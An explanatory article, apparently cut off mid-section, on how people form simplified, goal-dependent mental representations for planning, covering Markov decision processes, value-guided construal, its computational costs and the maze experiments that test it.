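# Goal-dependent simplified mental representations in human planning

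## What does it mean to plan with a simplified picture of the world?

Planning is choosing what to do before doing it. A person imagines possible actions, compares their likely results and picks one. People do this all day with limited time, memory and attention, even though a trip to the grocery store involves more facts than anyone could take into account. They manage it partly by using a simplified picture of the situation that leaves out most of the details. Which details they keep seems to depend on what they are trying to do.

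Planning with a simplified picture of the world is usually compared to using a map. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) compares a satellite photograph of Princeton, New Jersey, with two maps of the town, one for cyclists and one for drivers. The photograph is full of trees, houses and cars that don't help anyone plan a journey. A cyclist needs the paths through the parks and the quiet back streets, while a driver needs the one-way systems and the car parks instead. Neither map is more accurate, and each leaves out details that users of the other need. Including everything would not help. Ho and colleagues recall a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers try to put every detail of a country on one map and end up with a map the size of the country.

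### Representing a task and computing a plan

To plan, a person represents the task by settling which things exist, what actions are possible, and what follows from each action. They then compute a plan by working out, within that representation, which actions lead to the goal. Either stage can go wrong. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to pull a coffee table across a living room and represents the table and the effect of pulling it, but not the couch. The plan is faultless given that representation, but in the actual room the person backs into the couch. Thinking harder about how to pull the table would not have prevented this, because the representation left out the couch. By contrast, a chess player who sees the whole board and knows all the rules, but looks only one move ahead, has a complete representation and fails by computing too little.

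Most research has concentrated on how people compute a plan. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who founded the modern study of problem solving in the late 1950s, proposed that people solve unfamiliar problems by heuristic search. Ohlsson (2012) describes this search in *The Problems with Problem Solving* as a process in which a person imagines taking an action, anticipates its outcome, and backs up if they judge that the outcome is not an improvement. The search takes place in a "problem space" made up of a mental representation of the problem, a goal, and the actions the person is prepared to consider.

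Most problems have too many possible sequences of moves to search them all. If each position offers 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. Researchers are therefore interested in heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to look at and what to skip. In the river-crossing puzzle Missionaries and Cannibals, three of each must cross in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries. A natural heuristic is to prefer moves that put more people on the far bank. Ohlsson points out that this heuristic is wrong in some positions, which is why clever people can stay stuck on the puzzle for minutes.

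All of this takes the representation as given. In the chess case, the theory assumes a player who already has the board, the pieces and the rules in mind, and the shortcuts only limit which sequences of moves the player simulates. A post on Springer Nature's community site, also titled *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, discusses the Princeton research and describes the later literature in the same way. It divides planning into forming a representation and then using it to plan, and says that research has generally dealt with the second stage.

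In 1971, Newell and Simon acknowledged that their answer raised another question: how does someone who meets an unfamiliar task come up with a problem space for it? They made little progress on this question. Ohlsson finds their discussions of it either short or unconvincing, and they themselves called this part of their theory tentative and incomplete.

A well-known puzzle shows how much the choice of representation can matter. Take a chessboard of 64 squares and cut off two diagonally opposite corners. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the remaining 62? Someone who pictures the board as an arrangement of squares has to search through an enormous number of possible layouts. Someone who tracks only how many dark and light squares are still uncovered can answer without searching. The missing corners were the same colour, so the counts start at 30 and 32. Each domino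 covers one square of each colour, which lowers both counts by one, so they can never reach zero together and the dominoes can't cover the board. Discarding the position of every square makes this representation better for answering this question, but useless for working out where the next domino fits.

### Writing a task down

Comparing representations with any precision requires a standard notation for tasks, and the one that both psychologists and computer scientists use is the Markov decision process. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives its parts:

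- a set of states, meaning the ways the world can be
- a set of actions
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state
- a reward function, which attaches a number to what happens
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less
- the probability of starting in each state

An agent here is anything that perceives and acts. "Markov" means that the next state and reward are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

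Abel's first worked example is a small grid familiar from AI textbooks. It is four squares wide and three high, with a wall where the second square of the middle row would be, so eleven squares are open. The state is the square the agent is in. The actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall or off the edge has no effect. The agent starts at the bottom left. Entering the top right square brings a reward of +1, entering the square just below it brings −1, and either event ends the round. Every other move brings 0. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the agent's objective is to make the sum

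$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

as large as possible, where $r_0$ is the reward for the first move, $r_1$ for the second, and so on. Two routes do equally well: up the left side and along the top, or along the bottom and up the third column. Both take five moves and earn 0.99⁴, about 0.96. Two wasted moves would bring that down to about 0.94. A plan, which this literature calls a policy, assigns an action to every square, so that the agent knows what to do wherever it ends up.

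The reward function, which Ho and colleagues call a utility function, represents what an agent is trying to bring about. How well it does this is still debated. Abel assumes the reward hypothesis, named by Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. He adds that the hypothesis deserves a proper philosophical treatment. In machines, the goal that a trained system ends up pursuing can also differ from the reward that engineers used to train it.

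### Abstractions, and what they depend on

An abstraction discards information about something but keeps enough to answer some questions about it. The LessWrong post *a thorough introduction to abstraction* uses the example of a street map of New York City. The map omits potholes, water mains and building façades, so a plumber couldn't use it to find a water main, but people can still use it to reliably judge distances and whether one place can be reached from another.

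State abstraction applies this idea to Markov decision processes. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe it as treating groups of states as indistinguishable by ignoring irrelevant information, which usually lets a decision maker find a solution faster. Abel gives the example of a hiker walking back to a tent on the far side of a river. Shifting clouds, a stronger breeze or a passing bird don't change the hiker's abstract state, but reaching the bridge does. A handful of abstract states (a few regions of forest, the bridge and the camp) is enough to plan the walk. The simplified representations that Ho and colleagues study, which they call construals, are closely related, but they drop causes and effects, such as bumping into the couch, rather than merging states.

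Whether the bird is relevant depends on the hiker's goal. If the hiker had come to photograph birds, the bird would have been the one thing worth noticing. An abstraction is reward-relative when its best form depends on the reward function.

In the grid, changing only the rewards can change which squares an agent groups together. Suppose the agent groups squares whenever the same move is best from each of them. This is the coarsest grouping in a hierarchy of state abstractions that *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes. Under the original rewards, the second and third squares of the top row belong together, because the best move from both is right. If the two rewards are swapped, so that the top right square brings −1 and the square below it +1, the best move from the second square is still right. From the third it is now down, since moving right would end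 the round with a loss, so the two squares no longer belong together. The best move from the third square of the middle row changes from up to right, so that square joins the second square of the top row. The walls and the effects of every action are the same as before.

Some changes of reward, such as doubling both numbers, leave the groups the same. Some abstractions are also useful to agents with very different aims. The LessWrong post gives the example of a gas, whose pressure one can predict from the number of particles and their average energy, without tracking each particle. An agent's purpose determines whether it cares about the pressure, but has much less influence on which summary predicts it. Reward-relativity is therefore probably best thought of as a matter of degree.

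### Depending on a reward and having a different one

Two claims about reward are easy to confuse. The first concerns one agent: its abstractions depend on its reward, so that with another reward it would have done better to carve up the world differently. The second concerns a pair of agents: their rewards differ. It helps to write the best abstraction for an agent as

$$\phi^*(E, R, L)$$

where $E$ is the environment, including what the agent can do in it, $R$ is the reward function, and $L$ stands for the agent's limits of memory and computation. To say that abstractions are reward-relative is to say that $\phi^*$ changes as $R$ changes while $E$ and $L$ stay fixed. To say that a person and a machine have different purposes is to say that $R_{\text{person}} \neq R_{\text{machine}}$.

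Neither claim implies the other. Two people cycling to the same station for the same train have abstractions that depend on their purpose, but they can use the same map because their purpose is the same. Drivers with different destinations have different rewards, but they can probably share a road map too. Different purposes produce different abstractions only if the abstractions are reward-relative and the purposes differ in a way that affects the abstractions.

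Agents with the same purpose can also form different abstractions, because $E$ or $L$ differs. This makes the Princeton maps a slightly misleading example. A cyclist and a driver may both just want to get to the station quickly, and much of the difference between their maps arises because only the cyclist can ride through the park. A single cyclist who races for a train in the morning and shows a visitor the old buildings in the afternoon would be a clearer example of how purpose changes the map.

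People with the same goal and the same information can still use different kinds of problem space. Ohlsson describes a puzzle in which people read a few statements about a stack of coloured blocks and must say which block is immediately below the blue one. Some try to picture the whole stack and read off the answer. Others use the statements one at a time to rule out every answer but one.

### Unfamiliar and alien

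An abstraction can differ from one's own and still be understandable. A driver who has never opened a cycling map can learn to read it in a minute. The word "alien" tends to obscure this because writers on AI use it for several things. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) separates four: abilities beyond human ones, goals that diverge from what people intended, ideas that people were unlikely to come up with, and internal distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Only the last puts anything beyond human understanding. A goal can diverge widely from what people intended and still be easy to describe, for example keeping every car park in Princeton full.

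The word "alien" is most useful when kept for abstractions that people could not grasp even with effort and explanation. An abstraction that people do not use but could learn to use is better called unfamiliar.

Much of what people call alien is only unfamiliar. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) discusses 2023 work in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The paper calls these concepts alien but learnable. If grandmasters can learn them, the concepts are only unfamiliar, at least to people who play chess that well.

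*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether a person has grasped such a concept by showing them new examples, such as board positions nobody has discussed, and checking how accurately they predict whether the machine's concept applies. Passing is good evidence that the concept is within human reach, but failing is weaker evidence that it is not, since the teaching may have been poor or too short. Whether present-day models contain any truly alien abstractions is unsettled. Pierucci and colleagues argue that such abstractions are possible, but treat their existence in trained models as an empirical question.

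Human abstractions seem to depend on purpose too. If they do, dependence on reward cannot by itself put a machine's abstractions beyond human understanding. If something else does, it might be that the machine has a different purpose, or it might be something that has little to do with purpose, such as what the machine can perceive or how much it can hold in memory.

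## How would an ideal planner with limited resources choose what to represent?

The best simplification depends on the environment, the reward and the planner's limits. Ho and colleagues proposed a theory, called value-guided construal, of how to identify the best one in a given case. According to the theory, a construal, or simplified representation, is good if it has few parts and planning with it leads to good results in the real situation. Keeping the couch in mind takes some effort, which is only worthwhile if it stops the person from backing into the couch.

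Value-guided construal is an example of resource-rational analysis, which models human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. Older models of rational choice assumed that people pick the action with the highest expected utility, as if working that out took no time or effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, trace the alternative to Herbert Simon's argument in the 1950s that good ways of deciding have to suit the mind's limits as well as the environment, and to AI researchers who looked for the best program that a given machine can run. In one formulation, from *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), an agent maximises expected utility minus a penalty for the computations it performs. Ho and colleagues instead apply the penalty to the contents of the representation.

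### Building a construal from causes and effects

The theory starts from a set of primitive cause-effect relations. In the living room, these include walking into the couch and hitting it, and pulling on the coffee table and moving it. Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes in which a person moves a dot across a grid to a goal. The primitives in these mazes are the effect of pressing an arrow key, the effect of bumping into the central walls, and a separate effect for each obstacle.

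Each primitive is a function $\phi_i(s' \mid s, a)$. It takes the present state $s$, an action $a$ and a possible next state $s'$, and returns a number between 0 and 1. A construal $c$ is any subset of the primitives. To find out what a construal implies about the results of an action, one multiplies the functions in it:

$$P_c(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{\phi \in c} \phi(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of the products over all possible next states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Machine learning researchers call this way of combining distributions a product of experts. If any single function assigns an outcome 0, that outcome has probability 0.

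Suppose the dot is just to the left of an obstacle and the person presses the right arrow. In *Control of mental representations in human planning* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, the movement function gives the square on the right a probability of 0.99999 and staying put a probability of 0.00001. If the obstacle's function gives 0 to entering its square and 1 to staying put, the products are 0 and 0.00001, and rescaling them gives staying put a probability of 1. Without the 0.00001 chance of staying put, both products would be 0 and could not be rescaled. If the construal leaves the obstacle out, the product doesn't include the obstacle's function, and the person plans as if the dot could pass through the obstacle.

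### Planning in one world and acting in another

Once a person has a construal, they compute the plan that is best within it, $\pi_c$. The plan's score, however, depends on what happens when they follow it in the real task. Ho and colleagues call this score the behavioural utility of the plan:

$$U(\pi_c) = \mathbb{E}_{P,\, \pi_c}\left[ U(s_0) + U(s_1) + U(s_2) + \dots \right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $s_1$ is the state after one step, and so on, and $U$ gives the utility of each. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that could happen when the person follows the plan $\pi_c$ and the transition function $P$ determines the result of each action. $P$ has no subscript $c$ because it is the real transition function, which includes the couch. A construal therefore affects the score only through the plan it produces, so even a very inaccurate construal scores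 no lower for its inaccuracy if its plan happens to work.

The value of representation is the behavioural utility minus the number of primitives in the construal:

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Ho and colleagues justify counting primitives by comparing a construal to a computer program that gets longer as it describes more effects. They chose not to also count the time or memory that a particular planning method needs, because they wanted to assume as little as possible about how people compute plans.

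The calculation has two nested loops. The inner loop finds the best plan for a given construal, and the outer loop compares construals and picks the one with the highest value of representation. Earlier theories of planning, including Newell and Simon's, had only an inner loop. The two approaches are compatible, because a person could choose a construal and then use heuristic search to plan within it. For example, a chess player might first ignore half the board and then look only at the promising moves on the other half.

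### Three corridors

Suppose three corridors lead from a starting square to a goal. The middle one takes 8 steps, but obstacle A blocks it. The right one takes 10 steps, and obstacle B blocks it. The left one also takes 10 steps and is open. A third obstacle, C, stands in a corner away from all three corridors.

Each step costs 1 until the dot reaches the goal, and each obstacle in the construal also costs 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, ten steps cost

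$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^9 \approx 9.56$$

With a penalty of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a planner that never reaches the goal accumulates a total penalty of $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$. When two routes look equally short, the planner picks one at random.

| Construal | What happens | Behavioural utility | Obstacles kept | Value of representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {} | Takes the middle corridor and gets stuck at A | −100 | 0 | −100 |
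| {A} | Takes the left or the right corridor at random, and gets stuck at B half the time | −54.78 | 1 | −55.78 |
| {A, B} | Takes the left corridor | −9.56 | 2 | −11.56 |
| {A, B, C} | Takes the left corridor | −9.56 | 3 | −12.56 |

The planner with the empty construal loses 100 because the construal never changes, so they keep trying to move up the middle corridor and push against A indefinitely. The best construal is {A, B}. Adding C lowers the score by 1 without changing the route. The other four subsets also score lower than {A, B}: {B} and {C} score −101, {B, C} scores −102 and {A, C} scores −56.78.

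The planner with the best construal never goes near obstacles A or B, but both are worth representing because a planner who left them out would choose the wrong corridor. An obstacle's relevance is therefore different from its closeness to the path, and this difference matters a great deal for testing the theory.

The value of representing an obstacle also depends on which others are in the construal. Adding B to the empty construal lowers its value from −100 to −101, because the planner still walks into A, but adding B to {A} raises the value by about 44. If the right corridor took 12 steps instead of 10, B would not be worth representing, because a planner who knew only about A would already prefer the left corridor. The value of {A} would then be −10.56, compared with −11.56 for {A, B}.

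The exact penalty per obstacle, set to 1 here, matters little, since {A, B} stays the best construal at any penalty above 0 and below about 45. This is because representing another obstacle can only rule out routes the planner would otherwise consider. If the planner's chosen route is open in the real maze, no shorter one exists. A plan in this kind of maze therefore either works as well as any plan could or risks leaving the dot stuck, so the planner mostly needs the smallest set of obstacles that avoids getting stuck. The balance between effort and reward would matter more in a task where overlooking something caused only a short delay.

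The size of the stakes could also matter in such a task. Doubling every utility does not change the best plan, but it can change the best construal, because the penalty for representing something stays at 1. An oversight that lowers utility by 0.6 is not worth preventing, but it becomes worth preventing when doubling raises the loss to 1.2.

Now suppose the goal moves into C's corner while every wall and obstacle stays where it is. C blocks the direct route, which would take 4 steps. An open route around it takes 6, and neither route goes near A or B. A planner with the empty construal takes the direct route, gets stuck and scores −100. A planner with {A, B}, previously the best construal, does the same and scores −102. Six steps lower the score by about 5.85, so {C} scores −6.85 and {A, B, C} scores −8.85. The best construal has changed from {A, B} to {C}, which have no obstacle in common.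 Only the reward function has changed, so the best construal depends on it.

### From values to probabilities

People don't always find the best option, so Ho and colleagues model the choice of a construal as partly random. Better construals are more probable, according to what statisticians call a softmax rule:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\{\mathrm{VOR}(c)/\alpha\}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that each probability is proportional to the expression on the right. The number $\alpha$, called the temperature, determines how random the choice is. When it is close to 0, the planner nearly always picks the best construal, and when it is large, the choice is close to a lottery. The probability that a planner represents a particular obstacle is then the total probability of all the construals that contain it:

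$$P(\text{Obstacle}_i) = \sum_{c} [\phi_{\text{Obstacle}_i} \in c]\, P(c)$$

The square bracket is 1 if the construal contains the obstacle and 0 if it doesn't.

Ho and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 for the predictions they registered in advance. With the goal at the end of the corridors, {A, B} is worth 1 more than {A, B, C}, which at this temperature makes it $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable. The planner therefore almost always represents A and B and leaves out C. With $\alpha$ at 1, the probability of representing C would rise to 0.27. The low temperature makes most of the predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1. Of the 84 obstacles in the first twelve mazes, only two received a probability between 0.10 and 0.90. Ho and colleagues could then check these probabilities against how well people remembered each obstacle.

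### Revising a construal along the way

A planner who pushes against A forever is a poor model of a person. Someone who bumped into an unexpected obstacle would notice it and think again. Ho and colleagues therefore extended the model so that the planner chooses a construal afresh at every step. The planner pays only for what the new construal adds to the old one, while keeping or dropping something is free. If $c$ is the present construal and $d$ the next one, the value of being in state $s$ with construal $c$ is

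$$V(s, c) = U(s) + \max_{d} \Big( \mathbb{E}\left[ V(s', d) \right] - |d \setminus c| \Big)$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[V(s', d)]$ is the average value of the state $s'$ that the planner actually reaches after following $d$'s plan for one step. The term $|d \setminus c|$ is the number of primitives in $d$ but not in $c$. Without this penalty, the planner would have no reason to keep a construal from one step to the next.

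A planner loses much less from a mistake if they can revise the construal. Suppose the goal in the three-corridor example is back in its first position, and ignore the discount for simplicity. A planner who represents both A and B at the start loses 2 points for the obstacles and 10 for the steps, a total of 12. A planner who starts with only A goes left half the time and loses 11 points. The other half of the time they go right, add B to the construal after one step, turn back and take the left corridor, losing 14 points for 12 steps and two obstacles. On average they lose 12.5 points. Starting without B is therefore only half a point worse than starting with it, compared with about 44 points worse when the construal was fixed. The penalty for representing an obstacle hardly mattered then, but now it has a real influence on what the planner should do.

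In this version, the planner can include an obstacle in the construal for only part of the journey, so Ho and colleagues predict attention to an obstacle from the share of time it is represented. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that people should therefore remember obstacles near the goal more strongly than those near the start, because obstacles near the goal matter for the whole plan and those near the start matter only briefly.

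### What the model holds fixed

In the model, a construal has the same states, actions and utilities as the real task. The planner therefore knows every square of the grid and every available move, and never forgets part of the goal. The primitives are also fixed, so the planner chooses which obstacles to include but not what counts as an obstacle. In the maze calculations, every construal includes the movement rule and the central walls, and the planner selects only among the obstacles.

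In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), other researchers apply value-guided construal to driving, where a construal determines which cars are part of the state. An overtaking driver who represents only the car they are passing might plan a manoeuvre that ends in a crash with a car in the passing lane. A construal that includes the other cars has a higher behavioural utility. Here the construal changes the description of the situation as well as its causes and effects, but the driver still selects from a list of cars that the researchers supply.

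Because of these assumptions, value-guided construal only partly answers the question Newell and Simon left open of where a problem space comes from. The theory explains how a person with a full inventory of the task could decide which items to keep, but not where the inventory comes from. In the domino puzzle, the useful step was to count the squares' colours instead of tracking their positions. Nobody could reach that representation by deleting items from a list of rules about where dominoes fit, unless the list already included colour.

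The measured complexity of a representation also depends on how the modeller divides the scene into objects. A long barrier adds 1 to the complexity if the modeller lists it as one obstacle, and can add 3 if the modeller lists it as three. This matters little in a maze of separate blue blocks, which most people would probably divide up in the same way. A cluttered kitchen has no such obvious units, so the number of things represented there depends partly on the person counting them.

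### The cost of finding the best construal

To calculate the theory's predictions, Ho and colleagues had a computer evaluate every possible construal of a maze. For each construal, it computed the best plan, scored how well that plan worked in the real maze, and subtracted the number of obstacles in the construal. A maze with 7 obstacles has $2^7$, or 128, construals, and a room with 30 objects would have more than a billion. This search includes computing the plan that takes everything into account, and a planner who had already computed that plan could simply use it.

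Chen and colleagues raise the regress objection to value-guided construal, crediting the underlying point to Russell and Wefald (1991). They argue that calculating a construal's exact utility requires simulating the full environment, so searching for the best construal takes more computation than including every object from the start. In the three-corridor example, a planner using this method plans eight times to learn that C can be left out, and saves the effort of representing one obstacle. Judging each obstacle separately would be unreliable, because B is worth nothing without A but 44 with it.

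The computation was demanding even for the researchers. To speed up fitting the version with revisable construals to people's responses, they considered only construals of three obstacles.

The word "regress" comes from a more general form of the problem, which *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes. An agent that lacks the resources to search for the best plan might decide to maximise each plan's utility minus a penalty for the effort of evaluating it. But solving this new maximisation problem also takes effort. If the agent takes that effort into account, it faces a third problem, and so on without end. Value-guided construal runs into both difficulties because its formula penalises the planner for the construal they end up with, but not for the work of choosing it.

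Ho and colleagues reply that the model is a standard of optimality, not a description of a mental process. They do not claim that people go through the possible construals one by one. They wanted to find out whether people's planning is consistent with the best construal, and they left the question of how people find or learn it to later research. Their reply fits a distinction that Lieder and Griffiths take from the neuroscientist David Marr. A computational-level theory describes the problem a mind has to solve and the ideal solution, while an algorithmic-level theory describes the steps the mind takes to solve it. Value-guided construal is a computational-level theory, and the regress objection applies only to an algorithm, which nobody has proposed as an account of human thought.

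The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain how people find their construals. If those construals do come close to the ideal, people must be finding them with much less computation. TheScienceBreaker's *How do people see, simplify, and solve problems?*, a plain-language account of the theory, mentions two possibilities. A person could start with the simplest construal and add details only as needed, or rely on background knowledge, as a chess player does who includes the queen because it is the strongest piece. A planner might also do the demanding computation in advance. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a 1989 method by Russell and Wefald that precomputes parts of an agent's reasoning about its own reasoning, so that the agent can quickly estimate what a further computation would achieve.

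There is also some doubt about whether this is the right standard for a planner with limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths point out that the best program a given machine can run is, by definition, one that the machine can run. A planner, however, may be unable to find the construal with the highest value of representation.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters by penalizing search as well as representation. They generated 40 random grid worlds and scored several planning methods on route length, the number of objects represented and the amount of search, with a wide range of penalties for objects and search. A version of value-guided construal, which they had adapted to use heuristic search, scored best only when search had no penalty and the penalty for objects was low. When the penalty was high for search and low for objects, the best method was to represent everything,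 as the regress objection would suggest. At most other settings, a model that adds objects to its construal while it plans scored best. The construal that is ideal by Ho and colleagues' measure is therefore ideal if finding it carries no penalty, but otherwise a planner will usually do better with another method.

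## What do the maze experiments show?

Value-guided construal may be a poor standard for a planner who has to work to find the best construal, but it could still describe what people end up representing. Ho and colleagues tested whether it does in a series of preregistered online experiments. The planning experiments included 825 people after exclusions. The researchers compared the obstacles these people noticed, remembered or looked at in the mazes with the obstacles in the best construal.

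Nobody can observe a construal directly, so most of the experiments rely on the assumption that people are more aware of an obstacle, and remember it better, if it was part of the construal they planned with.

### The first experiment

Each maze was an 11 × 11 grid with black walls forming a plus sign in the middle and seven blue obstacles shaped like Tetris pieces. Participants first saw only the walls. When they pressed the space bar, the dot, the goal and the obstacles appeared, and they could start moving at once. A green square on the goal shrank whenever they paused, and they earned ten cents for each maze they finished before the square disappeared. They had about five seconds to think before the first move and one second between later moves.

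After each maze, participants saw it again with each of its seven obstacles highlighted in turn, and rated on an eight-point scale how aware of that obstacle they had been "at any point". The analysis covered 161 people, who each solved twelve mazes with a total of 84 obstacles.

Ho and colleagues sorted the obstacles by whether their probability of being in the construal was above 50% under the theory, and again by whether their average rating was in the upper half of the scale. The two sortings agreed far more often than chance would explain, with an effect size of 0.52, which is conventionally considered large. If each sorting had split the obstacles evenly, an effect size of 0.52 would mean that they agreed on about three-quarters of the obstacles.

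When individual ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an obstacle's rating rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation of predicted probability. The standard deviation of probabilities can't exceed 0.5, so an obstacle with a predicted probability near 1 scored at least about 0.27 higher than one with a probability near 0, or almost two steps on the original eight-point scale. People were clearly more aware of the obstacles that mattered, although they did not separate them from the others as sharply as the theory does.

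The significance tests on individual ratings probably overstate the evidence, with a chi-squared value of 2,297 where anything above 4 would count as significant. The analysis allows for differences between people and between mazes, but not for the possibility that an obstacle is memorable for reasons of its own. If one obstacle happens to be especially noticeable, 161 people's ratings of it count almost as 161 separate pieces of evidence. A simpler test avoids this problem by comparing the average ratings of 84 obstacles. As Yang points out in *Replication of initial experiment from Mark Ho et al. (2022)*, recruiting more people for this test only makes each obstacle's average more precise. The simpler test still finds a large effect.

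### Planning before moving

In the first experiment, people could see the obstacles as they moved, so they might have noticed some of them only while passing. Ho and colleagues then tested 162 people on a version in which all the blue obstacles vanished after the first step but still blocked the dot. Participants had up to a minute to plan before that step. On a random half of the mazes, the trial stopped after two steps and participants immediately answered the awareness questions.

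The ratings still followed the predictions. An increase of one standard deviation in an obstacle's predicted probability was associated with a rise in its awareness rating of 0.115 when people completed the maze and 0.106 when the trial stopped early. In the trials that stopped early, people had planned a route but had hardly begun to follow it, so whatever made them more aware of some obstacles than others had mostly happened before they moved.

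### Obstacles that matter but are far away

Most obstacles that affect a plan are also close to the route, so someone who only noticed obstacles near the route would give much the same ratings as someone who had formed the best construal. To distinguish these two possibilities, Ho and colleagues designed four "critical" mazes with obstacles that, like A and B in the three-corridor example, were important for choosing a route but lay far from the best route.

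The experiment with these mazes also included a stricter memory test. The obstacles again vanished after the first step. Afterwards, 78 of the 156 participants saw a grid containing only the black walls, one green obstacle and one yellow obstacle. They chose which of the two had been in the maze, with a 50% chance of guessing right, and said how confident they were. The other 78 gave awareness ratings as before.

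The recall test has an advantage over the ratings because it leaves out the rest of the maze. People who see the whole maze again can work out which obstacles should have mattered and rate them accordingly, even if they paid no attention to them at the time. This is much harder in the recall test.

People remembered relevant obstacles better. Each standard deviation increase in predicted probability multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9. Someone with a 70% chance of correctly placing one obstacle would have about an 82% chance with an obstacle whose predicted probability was one standard deviation higher. With the same increase, confidence rose by 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale. In the other half of the group, awareness ratings rose by 0.175.

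### Looking at a maze and moving through it

Looking at the maze or moving through it could affect which obstacles participants remember, even without planning. An obstacle might stand out because of its shape or position, or because the dot passed close to it. Ho and colleagues tested each possibility with new participants who had nothing to plan.

In the perception control, 88 people saw patterns identical to the critical mazes, but their task was to press a key if a red dot appeared. Ho and colleagues matched each person to a participant in the planning experiment and showed them each pattern for as long as that participant had studied the maze before moving. The 88 people then took the same recall test, with "obstacle" changed to "tile". If some obstacles were simply more eye-catching, these people should have remembered the same ones as the planners.

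In the execution control, 80 people moved the dot through the mazes by collecting "breadcrumbs", which appeared every two steps along the path an earlier participant had taken. They made the same moves as that participant without having to work out where to go. If people remembered obstacles because they had moved past them, this group's memory should have matched the planners'. Further groups did both tasks and gave awareness ratings.

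Neither control fully explained the planners' answers. Ho and colleagues predicted the planners' responses from each obstacle's average score in the two control groups, then checked whether adding value-guided construal improved the prediction. It did on all three measures. For recall accuracy, its coefficient fell only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.58, so a one-standard-deviation increase in predicted probability still multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8. The coefficient fell by more than half for confidence, from 0.104 to 0.039, and for awareness, from 0.175 to 0.054.

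More than half of the effect on confidence and about two thirds of the effect on awareness therefore overlap with what people report after only looking at a maze or being led through it. The first experiment used only awareness ratings, so it supports the theory less strongly than its main results appear to. The recall test, where answers could be right or wrong, gives the clearest sign that planning itself affects what people remember.

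### Uncovering obstacles with the mouse

Memory tests come after planning is over, so Ho and colleagues hid the obstacles from the start to follow planning as it happened. Participants saw the dot and the goal, and could reveal one obstacle at a time by moving the mouse over it. The obstacle disappeared when the mouse moved off it, and participants could not reveal any more obstacles once they began to move the dot. In this version, 167 people solved the first twelve mazes and 179 solved the critical ones.

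Each standard deviation increase in predicted probability roughly doubled the odds that someone would uncover an obstacle. Among the obstacles people did uncover, the same increase was associated with about 17% more viewing time in the first twelve mazes and 45% more in the critical ones.

How long people viewed an obstacle is probably better evidence than whether they uncovered it. People had to uncover an obstacle to find out whether it mattered, so where they pointed the mouse partly reflects their search for relevant obstacles, which value-guided construal does not model. Viewing time partly reflects what they did with an obstacle after finding it.

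The table lists the nine measures from the planning experiments. The third column gives how much each measure changes per standard deviation of predicted probability. The last column gives the share of the variation between obstacles' average scores that the version of the theory with revisable construals could explain.

| Mazes and measure | People | Change per standard deviation | Variation explained |
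|---|---|---|---|
| First twelve, awareness | 161 | +0.13 | 53% |
| First twelve, obstacles vanish, awareness | 162 | +0.11 to +0.12 | 44% |
| Critical, recall accuracy | 78 | odds × 1.9 | 87% |
| Critical, confidence | 78 | +0.10 | 81% |
| Critical, awareness | 78 | +0.175 | 74% |
| First twelve, uncovered or not | 167 | odds × 2.0 | 42% |
| First twelve, viewing time | 167 | +17% | 30% |
| Critical, uncovered or not | 179 | odds × 2.2 | 61% |
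| Critical, viewing time | 179 | +45% | 48% |

The percentages in the last column make the theory look somewhat better than it is. For each measure, Ho and colleagues tried 300 combinations of four settings that control how random the simulated planner is, and kept the one that fitted best. The theory also does best on the critical mazes, a set of only four that they designed to bring out its predictions. And the percentages describe averages over many people, so an obstacle with an average rating of 0.5 could be one that everybody half noticed, or one that half the participants noticed and the others ignored.

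### Could the pattern be a side effect of search?

The controls compare planning with not planning, so they can't show how people plan. Someone who kept every obstacle in mind and planned by heuristic search might still remember some obstacles better than others, because they would keep running into certain ones in their imagination. In the three-corridor maze, such a person would try the middle corridor and meet A, might try the right one and meet B, and would never come across C. Their memory would look just like that of someone who had chosen the construal {A, B}. On this account, the differences in awareness are a by-product of planning, whereas according to value-guided construal, people leave obstacles out to make planning easier.

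To tell these accounts apart, Ho and colleagues looked for mazes and obstacles where the predictions differ. They ran two heuristic search programs 200 times on each maze and counted how often each program came up against an obstacle between it and the goal. These programs simulate moves outward from the start, so they give an obstacle a high score if it lies near the start or in a promising dead end, whether or not it affects the final route. Value-guided construal scores an obstacle by whether it changes the plan, regardless of its distance from the start.

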